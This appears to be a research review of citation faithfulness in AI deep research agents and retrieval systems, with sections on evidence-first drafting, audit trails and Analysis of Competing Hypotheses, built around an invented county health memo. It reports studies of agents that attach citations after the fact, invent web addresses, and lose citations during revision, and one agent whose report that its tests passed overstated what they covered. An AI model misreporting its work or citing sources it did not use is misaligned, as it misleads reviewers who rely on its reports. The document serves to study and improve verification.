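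To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The model shouldn't cite a document for a phrase with no facts around it. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if the document was chosen at random, 57 per cent if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

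These figures give the rate at which the model cited documents that the researchers had altered, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. A page about penguins with "Emperor penguin" added might also be passable evidence about which penguin is biggest. Command R+ was also closer to post-hoc citation than it looks, since it wrote an answer without citations and then one with them. Wallat and colleagues call their test preliminary, and they ran it on only one model.

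Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with an added control and found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the base model, and one did so slightly more often. This makes sense because a model that answers correctly from memory earns the same reward as one that reads the document.

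A more direct test is to change the evidence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes replacing a value everywhere in the retrieved passages, including their titles, and asking the question again. If every "Berlin" becomes "Munich", a model that answers "Munich" used the passages, and one that still answers "Berlin" relied on memory. The researchers discard cases where the model gives both answers or neither. The test can't fully show how the model produced its original answer, because a model that normally relies on the document might trust its memory instead when the document contains an obvious falsehood.

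### Does it matter where the claim came from?

Scholars often write a sentence from memory and look up the reference afterwards, so the citation may not show where the claim came from. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to confirm an uncontroversial fact, such as the capital of Germany.

Adding citations after drafting matters much more when the available sources disagree. As the earlier example of twenty documents showed, a supporting document is much weaker evidence if someone searched for it to fit a finished sentence than if they picked it at random, although the citation is correct either way.

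Faithful citations can be weak evidence too. A model could search for "home visits reduce hospital admissions", read only the favourable studies it found and summarise them accurately. Every citation would be faithful, but the search terms would have determined the conclusion before the model read anything.

### The case for post-hoc citation

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets and recommended trying post-hoc citation first in high-stakes work. Two university library staff rated 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset. They judged 78 per cent of answers correct with post-hoc citation and 69 per cent with generation-time citation. They found false citations in 37 per cent of the post-hoc answers and 41 per cent of the generation-time answers.

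"Correct" here meant that the cited sources backed every claim in the answer, not that the answer was true. A citation counted as false if it was invented or pointed outside the dataset's list of sources. Since 78 and 37 add up to 115, at least 15 per cent of the post-hoc answers must have been rated correct and also had a false citation. An invented source can't back a claim, so some of the "false" citations were probably real sources missing from the list.

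The researchers also scored citations automatically. On FEVER, a dataset of claims for fact-checking, they summarised generation-time citation as having 94 per cent correctness and 27 per cent coverage, and post-hoc citation as having 75 per cent correctness and 74 per cent coverage. In their detailed results, this contrast depends heavily on the choice of method.

| Method tested on FEVER | Correctness | Coverage |
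|---|---|---|
| Generation-time, with ordinary retrieval | 77% | 70% |
| Generation-time, with written-out reasoning | 94% | 27% |
| Post-hoc, with ordinary retrieval | 67% | 75% |
| Post-hoc, with repeated retrieval and checking | 77% | 74% |

With ordinary retrieval, generation-time citation scored 10 points higher on correctness and 5 points lower on coverage, a much smaller trade-off. The coverage figures are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the share of the dataset's correct citations that appear in the response, which seems almost the same as their definition of recall, yet the method with 27 per cent coverage had 88 per cent recall.

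Nearly all the methods used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Larger current models might do better with either approach, and the ranking might change.

The recommendation is reasonable for someone with a finished text who wants readers to be able to look up as many of its statements as possible. But none of the measures tests whether a conclusion holds up against counter-evidence. Correctness in the table combines precision (the share of the system's citations that are on the dataset's list) with recall (the share of the list that the system found). A system gets no credit for finding a strong study that contradicts the conclusion. On FEVER, the post-hoc methods also had to attach a citation to a fixed statement, so they couldn't change or drop it whatever they found.

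This gap extends beyond one paper. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and sorted 300 measures into seven groups. One group covers preservation of the draft, which RARR introduced as a goal. Another covers factual accuracy, which would expose a wrong conclusion if the researchers already had the right answer. None measures whether a system looked for evidence against its answer.

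### What audits of AI research reports have found

Several studies from 2026 examined "deep research" agents, which search the web at length and write reports with citations. The easiest thing to check is whether a cited web address works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models and agents on one set of questions and found that 5 to 18 per cent of their addresses didn't load. Between 3 and 13 per cent also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, which suggests that the model had made them up. (Some may have been real pages that the archive missed.)

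Together, the two deep research agents apparently invented 10.7 per cent of their addresses, compared with 4.8 per cent for the ordinary models with search. Most of these came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3 per cent, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5 per cent.

This problem was easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of addresses confirmed as broken fell below 1 per cent for each. But the tool doesn't check whether a page supports the claim. If a model replaces a dead link with another page found for the same sentence, it is doing what Deloitte appeared to do with its false references.

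In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the content of cited pages. For the 11 proprietary models they tested, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the cited claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

The researchers then varied the number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of cited claims that the sources supported.

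| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. But their method may exaggerate the decline. When a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. Longer reports probably contain more sentences like that. The figures for two tool calls may also be based on very few claims.

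A model also did the judging, and such judgements depend heavily on their setup. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that showing the judge only the beginning of each source can inflate the rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Onweller and colleagues cut sources to 5,000 characters when they checked relevance. If they used the same shortened text to check facts, some of the "unsupported" claims may have had support later in the source. Automatic checks can also miss citations that don't support their claims. In the study that warned about shortened sources, a checker set to catch 90 per cent of easy mismatches caught only 37 per cent of more realistic ones.

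Many citations support only part of the claim they are attached to. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations from agents working on biomedical questions. One model classified 37 per cent as fully supporting the claim, 47 per cent as partly supporting it and 16 per cent as citing the wrong paper. A second model classified 11 per cent as citing the wrong paper. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some support in the full papers. Partial support deserves particular attention in policy work, because a paper reporting that admissions fell after a programme only partly supports the claim that the programme caused the fall.

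### Where the errors arise

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers collect and condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences in the final reports back through three such systems to find which agent introduced each error.

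Nvidia's AI-Q did best of the three, with citations that supported 59 per cent of the sentences that needed one, compared with 29 and 7 per cent for the others. About 85 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. Roughly 31 per cent of the final errors were hallucinations, meaning the material the agent had received didn't support the sentence. In the remaining errors, the agent had support for the sentence but relied on uncited notes, left out the citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed.

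A reviewer who finds a bad citation can't conclude that the writer invented the claim, because it may have come from a source the report doesn't cite. A claim with a correct citation may also have come from memory.

The most reliable material in AI-Q was text that the searcher had copied from a single document, which had mistakes in 4 per cent of cases. The researcher's notes, which combined several documents, had mistakes in 71 per cent of the sentences tested. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the notes, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger.

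Revising a report can also introduce errors into citations that have passed a check. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five deep research agents to revise their own reports. The agents made over 90 per cent of the requested changes but damaged 16 to 28 per cent of the content covered in the first version.

For the four agents that produced citations, the sources usually supported a smaller share of the cited claims after revision. The paper calls this share "citation faithfulness", but it measures what this report calls correctness. Even a request to change only the formatting lowered the share for OpenAI's agent by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The share for DR Tulu, an open model, changed much less. The share for Perplexity's agent fell most, by 56 to 67 points, when the researchers simply asked it to reflect on its report and revise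 it. In 68 per cent of those cases, it returned a report with no citations.

Chen and colleagues tried turning the feedback into a detailed editing plan and, separately, having another model make the revisions. Both methods preserved more of the content, but neither reliably protected the citations. With OpenAI's agent, requests for new content lowered the share of supported claims by 22 points without either change, 26 points with the editing plan, and 30 points with the separate reviser. If the head of department checks a memo's references and then asks for a shorter version with bullet points, someone needs to check the references again.

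### What a correct citation tells a reviewer

A reviewer who opens a cited source and finds that it supports the sentence knows that the source exists and that the writer reported it correctly on that point. Given the audits, this check is well worth making. But the source could be wrong, and the reviewer still doesn't know what else the search found.

A strict check might catch the county memo's mistake, because the four cited studies examined home visits elsewhere and can't support the sentence "The programme cut admissions by 15 per cent". But the analyst could satisfy the reviewer by adding "Research has found that home visits can reduce hospital admissions" and moving the four references there. The memo would still be wrong about the county, even though every citation would be correct.

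To find out where a claim came from, the reviewer needs a record of how the writer produced it. Timing is partial evidence. If the writer first opened a source after finishing a sentence, the sentence can't be based on that source unless the writer then revised it to fit. If the writer opened the source earlier, the sentence may be based on it, though a model could still have answered from memory. With an automated system, someone can change the source and run the task again to see whether the claim changes. For the memo, the file's history would show that the word "cut" was there before anyone opened any of the four studies, and the head of department could ask the analyst what finding would have led them to change it.

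## Does it help to gather evidence before drafting?

With evidence-first drafting, the analyst would never have had a finished sentence to find references for. A person or a model can follow the procedure in six steps:

1. Write down the question and the rules for which sources count.
2. Search with terms that fit any of the plausible answers.
3. Copy the relevant passages and figures into a table, word for word, with their sources.
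4. List every source opened but left out, with the reason.
5. Draft only from the table.
6. Check each sentence of the draft against the rows it relies on.

Suppose the analyst starts the county memo again this way. The question becomes "Did heart failure admissions fall more among patients who had visits than among similar patients who didn't?" The rule is to include any study that compared two such groups, in any country, so the analyst can't later drop an unfavourable trial for being foreign. The search term is "heart failure home visits hospital admissions", with no verb. By mid-afternoon the analyst has this (invented) table.

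| Source | What the analyst copied | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| County records | Admissions among visited patients fell 15% | Whether admissions fell |
| Records of three neighbouring counties without visits | Admissions fell 13%, 15% and 16% | Whether they would have fallen anyway |
| Regional hospital bulletin | Milder cases now go to day clinics | Another possible cause |
| Four studies from elsewhere | Visits reduced admissions | Whether visits can work |
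| Five studies from elsewhere | No clear difference | Whether visits can work |

A memo drafted from these rows might read: "Admissions among visited patients fell by 15 per cent, and by 13 to 16 per cent in neighbouring counties that had no visits. The figures give no sign that the visits made a difference, though they can't rule out a small effect." The word "cut" doesn't appear because no row supports it. The memo is no longer misleading, though the comparison is still crude because the nurses may have visited the sickest patients.

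Most of the improvement comes from the first step. If the analyst had written down the question "By how much did the visits cut admissions?", the other five steps could have gone perfectly without anyone requesting the neighbouring counties' figures.

### Older practices with the same aim

In a systematic review, researchers try to find and assess every study on a question. Many first publish a protocol, often in a public register such as PROSPERO, that fixes the question, the search, the rules for including studies and the outcomes that matter most. In 2010, Kirkham, Altman and Williamson compared 288 reviews from Cochrane, a network that reviews health research, with their protocols. At least one outcome had changed in 22 per cent of the reviews. Outcomes the reviewers had promoted were about 1.7 times as likely to be statistically significant as those they had left unchanged. Some reviewers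 admitted changing the main outcome after seeing trial results, and none of their reviews disclosed this.

So reviewers drift towards striking results, and a protocol lets outsiders detect this. The study can't show that protocols lead to truer conclusions, because it had no comparison group of reviews without them.

Physicists use a stricter method called blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves while deciding how to analyse the data. For example, software might add a secret number to every result, and the team removes it only after settling the analysis. In a 2015 *Nature* article, MacCoun and Perlmutter urged other fields to adopt the method. They noted that new estimates of physical constants had often been closer to the published values than their margins of error would predict, apparently because researchers looked harder for mistakes when a result surprised them.

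That history is suggestive, but medicine has more direct evidence for a related practice, keeping the people who assess outcomes from knowing which treatment each patient received. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) pooled 21 trials in which assessors with and without that knowledge had judged the same kind of outcome. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36 per cent on average, measured by odds ratios. The analyst could do something similar with little effort by having a colleague relabel the counties A to D, then deciding which figures are reliable before learning which county had the nurses.

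Wikipedia has an essay against writing articles "backward", meaning writing from memory and then looking for sources to attach. It advises editors to find good sources first and summarise them. The essay is advice from editors, not site policy, and is based on their experience rather than a test.

### Systems that choose quotations before writing

In their survey of text generation with evidence, Schreieder and colleagues counted 126 approaches that drew on outside sources. About 58 per cent retrieved documents before writing, and 18 per cent looked for them afterwards. A model that retrieves first can still post-rationalise its citations, so some systems make it pick out exact passages before it writes.

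*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. A model marks short passages in the documents, groups those that belong in the same sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group. The marked passages serve as the citations. People compared its output with that of a standard method, in which the same model, Google's Gemini, cited whole documents as it wrote.

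| Task and method | Sentences with full support | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, passages first | 94% | 35 seconds |
| Answering questions, standard method | 88% | 59 seconds |
| Summarising, passages first | 80% | 22 seconds |
| Summarising, standard method | 89% | 47 seconds |

Checking took roughly half as long, since readers had a few lines to look at instead of a whole document. Support for summaries was lower partly because a short passage had to contain everything in the sentence, and the missing details were often right next to the passage in the source. The researchers supplied the documents, so the experiment can't show whether choosing passages first makes a search fairer.

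*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free public tool that does its own searching. It retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts from scientific papers, keeps the 50 most relevant results, and has a model copy out quotations from each paper separately. The model then plans the sections, assigns quotations to them and writes. On 100 computer science questions, the tool scored 61.9 out of 100, and the next best system scored 59.5. It also had the best citations of the systems tested.

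The tool's advantage over a model without sources came from those citations. Gathering quotations first made the answers easier to check but not fuller. Judged only on what experts thought a good answer should contain, the tool scored 58.0, while the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 61.5 when it answered from memory.

The tool also departs from the procedure in two ways. The model plans its section themes without looking at the quotations, and if a section has none, it writes the section from memory and labels it "LLM Memory". Singh and colleagues had first tried a version restricted to the quotations. When the search found little relevant material, that version discussed whatever the quotations contained instead of answering the question. Experts also wanted background information in over 30 per cent of cases, even where the question didn't ask for it.

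Labelling the gaps is honest, but an outline written before anyone looks at the evidence can already contain a conclusion. Under the heading "How home visits reduce admissions", the writer would have to argue for the memo's mistaken claim whether or not any quotation supported it.

Other designs handle gaps in the evidence differently. The instructions in *VeriTrace* (2026) have a model plan the outline from findings that already have evidence and skip any section where the evidence is too thin. The instructions in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) require the model to record conflicts and gaps, and to explain in the report how the missing evidence affects it. The county memo would need the second approach, because if the analyst couldn't get the neighbouring counties' figures and skipped the subject, the councillor wouldn't know anything was missing.

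A model can quote a source exactly and still choose the quotation after writing the claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes FullCite, which makes a model follow every claim with a passage from a source. In one version, the software restricts quotations to words that occur in the document, so the model can't misquote. But the model writes each claim before it picks the passage, so it is still citing post hoc, one sentence at a time.

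### The case for a provisional draft

A rough answer can be a better starting point for a search than the question alone. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE, a method in which a language model invents a document that answers the question. The system then looks for real documents that resemble the invented one.

An encoder, written *f* below, turns any text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that similar texts get similar vectors. If the model invents *N* documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ for a question *q*, HyDE searches with their average:

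search vector = [ *f*(*d*₁) + … + *f*(*d*ₙ) + *f*(*q*) ] / (*N* + 1)

The invented documents may contain false details, but the real documents nearest to this average tend to be on the right subject and in the right style. Compared with searching with the question alone, HyDE raised a standard score for the top ten results from 44.5 to 61.3 on one set of web searches and from 42.1 to 57.9 on another. On questions about COVID-19, it raised the score from 27.3 to 59.3, slightly below the 59.5 for a traditional keyword search.

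Part of this gain may come from the model already knowing the answer. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested HyDE and a similar method on three collections of claims for fact-checking. When GPT-4o-mini invented the documents, HyDE found 68 per cent of the evidence on scientific claims if the invented text included something the true evidence implied, and 51 per cent if it didn't. Searching with the claim alone found 55 per cent overall. The pattern was similar across seven models.

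Yoon and colleagues conclude that such methods may be of limited use for new or obscure subjects. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 55 per cent covers all the claims, and those the model knew nothing about may have been harder for any method. But an analyst asking about one county's admissions is asking about just such a subject. A model couldn't have learned the answer in training, so it would invent a plausible document about home visits in general.

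*Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) describes a later method that avoids invented documents. A model judges the relevance of documents from the collection, and the system adjusts the search based on those judgements.

Google's Test-Time Diffusion Deep Researcher first writes a whole report, mostly from memory (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, 2025). It then generates a question about something missing or imprecise in the draft, searches for the answer and revises. It repeats this up to 20 times before writing the final report. The researchers also ran the system without the draft, so that it gathered its answers before writing.

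| Test | Without the draft | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Long reports (share preferred to OpenAI's) | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| Business reports (share preferred to OpenAI's) | 59.8% | 74.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| 200 of those questions that need searching | 30.6% | 33.9% |
| GAIA, a set of practical research questions | 63.0% | 69.1% |

This is evidence against a strict rule of never drafting first. The draft helped on all five tests, although the gain on the 200 search questions was only about seven questions. The last three tests have definite answers, so scores on them should have fallen if drafts had often made the system stick to its first mistake. Han and colleagues also found that the draft led to more varied search queries, presumably because a model is less likely to repeat a question when the draft shows what it has already covered.

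A smaller experiment in *VeriCite* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its system combines statements from an initial answer with statements drawn from selected evidence, and removing either source made the answers substantially less correct.

But these tests can miss one-sided evidence. The score that HyDE improved counts relevant documents regardless of which side they support. If ten relevant studies favour home visits and ten don't, a system that returns only the favourable ten gets a perfect score for its top ten results. The test of Google's long reports was somewhat better, because the judges looked for missing key information as well as helpfulness. However, a judge comparing two reports would still need to know about the day clinics to mark a report down for leaving them out, and an omission shared by both reports wouldn't affect the comparison.

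On the questions with definite answers, a one-sided search that led to a wrong answer would lower the score. However, Han and colleagues don't separate cases where the first draft was right from those where it was wrong, and the second group is the one that matters for the memo. Such systems have done less well on tests of balance. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit, DeepTRACE, which found that deep research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debatable questions.

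Searching by similarity may limit the slant a little. Rasheed and colleagues complain that such a search doesn't distinguish studies that support a treatment from those that refute it, since both mention the same things. This is a problem when choosing citations, but when gathering evidence it could mean that even a slanted draft retrieves studies from both sides, though no one measured this in these experiments.

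A sensible compromise is to use drafts for search ideas and then discard them. HyDE's averaging assumes that a question has one kind of answer, but for a disputed question, someone could invent a document for each side and search with each separately. Gao and Ma already instruct the model to write a counter-argument for one set of debates. The analyst could ask for one passage attributing the fall in admissions to the visits and another explaining it without them. The second passage might well mention a change in how hospitals admit patients, which a neutral search for "home visits" could easily miss.

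### Where the procedure can still fail

A model can have a conclusion before it drafts anything. Its training data probably included a good deal about home visits, and the resulting expectation can shape its search terms, outline and choice of passages, just as it would have shaped a draft. The assessments of Iraq's weapons showed that this happens to people too. It may be better to have the analyst or model record the expected conclusion in a separate note, which a reviewer can compare with the list of excluded sources.

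The choice of quotations can also mislead as much as the choice of sources. In the earlier example, each supporting document multiplies the odds of a claim by 3 and each of the others halves them. Suppose a search turns up 20 relevant documents, of which 6 support the claim and 14 don't. Together they count against the claim by about 22 to 1. If the model copies a passage from all six supporting documents but reports "nothing relevant" for half of the others, the evidence in the table favours the claim by almost 6 to 1. A draft that follows the table will then be wrong, even though every quotation in it is accurate.

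This could happen unintentionally. Scholar QA's model looks for quotations that directly help answer the question, and a sentence such as "we observed no significant difference" may seem less like an answer than a reported reduction does. However, the model reads each paper separately, so it can't favour a passage for agreeing with the previous paper, and the order of the search results should matter less than it did for the models that stopped reading after one document.

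Another protection is to keep a row for every document, including those that yielded nothing. The instructions in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) have the model return an empty list for any document without a relevant passage, so the omission is recorded. A reviewer can then open some of the documents with empty lists and find wrongly dropped studies, which checking the quotations would not reveal. Suppose the seven wrongly dropped studies are among 27 documents with empty lists. Opening five of the 27 at random gives an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one of the seven.

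Gathering evidence first also takes time. Borah and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a registered systematic review, the most demanding version, took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. Software has made lighter versions quick and cheap. Scholar QA takes about two and a half minutes and 50 cents per report. For the county memo, most of the extra work would be asking three neighbouring counties for their figures. The analyst may not have time for that, in which case they should say in the memo that nobody has made the comparison.

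### What a reviewer can check afterwards

A search record lists the terms someone used, the sources they opened, and the sources they rejected, with reasons. A claim-level audit trail goes further by connecting each statement in the report to the passages and steps behind it. A full log of a model's actions contains much of this information, but a reviewer would have to read the whole log to find the few lines relevant to one sentence.

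Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool that reorganises such a log so that a reviewer can start from a claim and work backwards. In one of their two demonstrations, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that its tests had passed. A reviewer could see from the reorganised log what those tests covered. The first tests checked only the main behaviour, and the agent later added a check for missing data, with its own test. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers catch more errors this way. They also warn that a model draws the connections and can get them wrong, so the tool keeps the original log one click away.

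There is better evidence that good records make claims checkable. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that reads papers, runs computing experiments and writes up the results. It stores the exact passages behind each idea and a record of every test. An audit with a fixed budget left 7 per cent of the links between XCIENTIST's claims and their evidence unverified, compared with 42 to 59 per cent for three other systems.

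The researchers then had a stronger model with web access recheck all 198 claims that the first audit couldn't verify. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and couldn't settle the other 28. With these mismatches added to those from the first audit, the mismatch rate was about 1 per cent for XCIENTIST and 8 to 19 per cent for the other systems. One of those systems had looked as accurate as XCIENTIST in the first audit, because most of its mismatches were among the claims left unverified.

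The figures are rough because each system made different claims, and people who reviewed 20 of the labels changed six. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the parts of XCIENTIST separately, so the stored passages may explain only part of the result.

Good records can still describe a bad search. Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for audit trails: how many claims a reader can trace, whether the sources really support them, how long checking takes, and "contradiction transparency". The last is

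conflicts reported ÷ conflicts among the sources retrieved

This measure would expose a report that omitted an unfavourable trial that the search had found. But if the search returned only favourable studies, the report would have no conflicts to disclose and would not be marked down. Interpreting the measure therefore also requires the search terms and the list of excluded studies.

Models can help with the last step, checking sentences against the table, if the request is worded carefully. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations, where the hard cases included pages from the right judgment that didn't support the point. Asking whether the specific page supported the claim, instead of accepting a page on the same topic, raised recall on hard cases by 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence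 Traceability* (2026), an agent labelled the relation between claim and evidence correctly 68 per cent of the time, but flagged 89 per cent of the cases that needed an author's attention. That is accurate enough to decide what a person should check first, but not to replace the person.

The head of department could start with the search terms and the rejected sources before reading the memo at all.

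## Does a matrix of competing hypotheses help?

The evidence table for the reworked county memo records what each source found, but the analyst still has to decide which explanation the evidence favours. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) gives each explanation its own column, and the analyst rates each piece of evidence against every explanation. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the method to counter confirmation bias and set it out in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*.

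ACH began as an optional tool. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes how this changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, and most analyst training programmes began to teach them. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. A 2009 US government handbook calls ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of material to absorb but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence for this.

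### The eight steps

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least against it ranks first.
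6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations to watch for.

For the county memo, the analyst might fill in the matrix like this, using the same invented evidence as before.

| Evidence | Mainly the visits | Mainly a change in hospital practice | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions among visited patients fell 15% | 2 | 2 | −1 |
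| Admissions fell 13–16% in three counties without visits | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Milder cases now go to day clinics | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Four studies from elsewhere found that visits reduced admissions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five studies from elsewhere found no clear difference | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The change in hospital practice ranks first, mostly because of the second row. The first row is the 15 per cent fall on which the original memo was based. Without the "chance" column, that row would have the same rating in every column, so step 4 would remove it.

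The totals also depend on how the analyst divides the evidence into rows. If each neighbouring county had its own row, the score for the visits would be −7 instead of −3. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that ACH gives no guidance on this. They cite an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

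### What the scoring ignores

Step 5 counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence.

| Hypothesis | Ratings | ACH score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

B ranks first, although four of the five pieces strongly support A and hardly anything supports B. To compare this with an ordinary calculation of probabilities, suppose that evidence rated 2 has a 0.9 probability of turning up if the hypothesis is true, and that the probabilities for 1, 0, −1 and −2 are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability of all five pieces is then

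if A is true: 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

if B is true: 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.026

The likelihood ratio therefore favours A by about 2.5 to 1.

ACH would get this example right if a rating of −2 meant "almost impossible". With the other figures unchanged, B becomes the most likely hypothesis once evidence rated −2 has a probability below 0.04. Heuer's emphasis on inconsistent evidence suits cases like that of a suspect with an alibi on video, who is probably innocent however many suspicious circumstances there are. But a single piece of evidence can rarely rule out a hypothesis about what a government is planning or why admissions fell.

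More generally, adding up the negative ratings is sure to rank the hypotheses in the same order as multiplying the probabilities only under three conditions. Evidence rated 0, 1 or 2 must be equally probable, each step below 0 must reduce the probability by the same factor, and the hypotheses must be equally likely to start with.

Analysts may also mean different things by −2. In another example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against A and that three pieces count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B −6 and ranks A ahead. One who uses it sparingly gives B −3 and ranks B ahead, and one in between gives B −5, which is a tie.

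ACH also has no step for prior probabilities, meaning how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. Such a step would have mattered a great deal in a puzzle that Mandel and colleagues set for real analysts. An imaginary region has four tribes: the Acanda (5 per cent of the population), the Bango (20), the Conda (30) and the Dengo (45). Analysts learned how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, were in each tribe, and which of these traits a detained person had. They then had to judge the probability that the person belonged to each tribe.

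If the traits are independent within each tribe, the right answers are 8 per cent for Acanda, 15 for Bango, 46 for Conda and 31 for Dengo. Someone who did the same calculation but ignored the sizes of the tribes would put Acanda first, at 36 per cent, and Conda second, at 33.

Adding up negative ratings might not have ranked the tribes. Suppose an analyst gives a tribe −2 for each trait on which only 10 per cent of its members match the detainee, −1 where 25 per cent match, and no negative rating where more do. All four tribes then score −7.

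### What happened when analysts used it

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups of 25. One group received ACH training just before the puzzle and had to apply ACH's eight steps to it. The other group received the training afterwards and could use any approach.

| Measure | ACH group | Control group | Perfect score |
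|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation between ratings of the evidence's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Both groups did badly. Random answers would have had an average error of 0.33. The ACH group's larger error could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), and the estimates are compatible with effects ranging from ACH reducing the error by 0.02 to raising it by 0.11. A large benefit on this puzzle is therefore unlikely, but the result is only weak evidence for Mandel and colleagues' warning that ACH can make assessments worse.

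The last row is much more favourable to ACH, because the difference was large and very unlikely to be chance. Analysts who had rated each piece of evidence against every tribe were better at recognising which evidence mattered, but this didn't help them estimate the probabilities. In the control group, people who rated the evidence well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, whereas in the ACH group there was almost no connection between the two.

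Mandel and colleagues suspect that the scoring rule is part of the problem, since it discards much of what analysts have just worked out. But that can't be the whole explanation. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) studied the written work from the same trial and found that the ACH-trained analysts had not followed all of the steps. Most counted the evidence for each hypothesis as well as the evidence against it.

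The control group was instructed to consider every hypothesis, identify the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. About 80 per cent of the group rearranged the information into a matrix of their own. The trial therefore shows little about what a matrix adds to unaided judgement. It's better evidence about whether ACH training improves on what analysts would do anyway when asked to compare four hypotheses.

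### Does it reduce confirmation bias?

An analyst could be less biased without being more accurate, so some experiments have measured bias directly. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research company what had caused the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*. Investigators have never settled whether the crew rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction ignited it, or a gun captain planted a device.

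Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. After each batch, they divided 100 points among the three explanations. Twelve people filled in an ACH matrix as they read. The other twelve filled one in only at the end, so that the researchers could compare the two groups' ratings.

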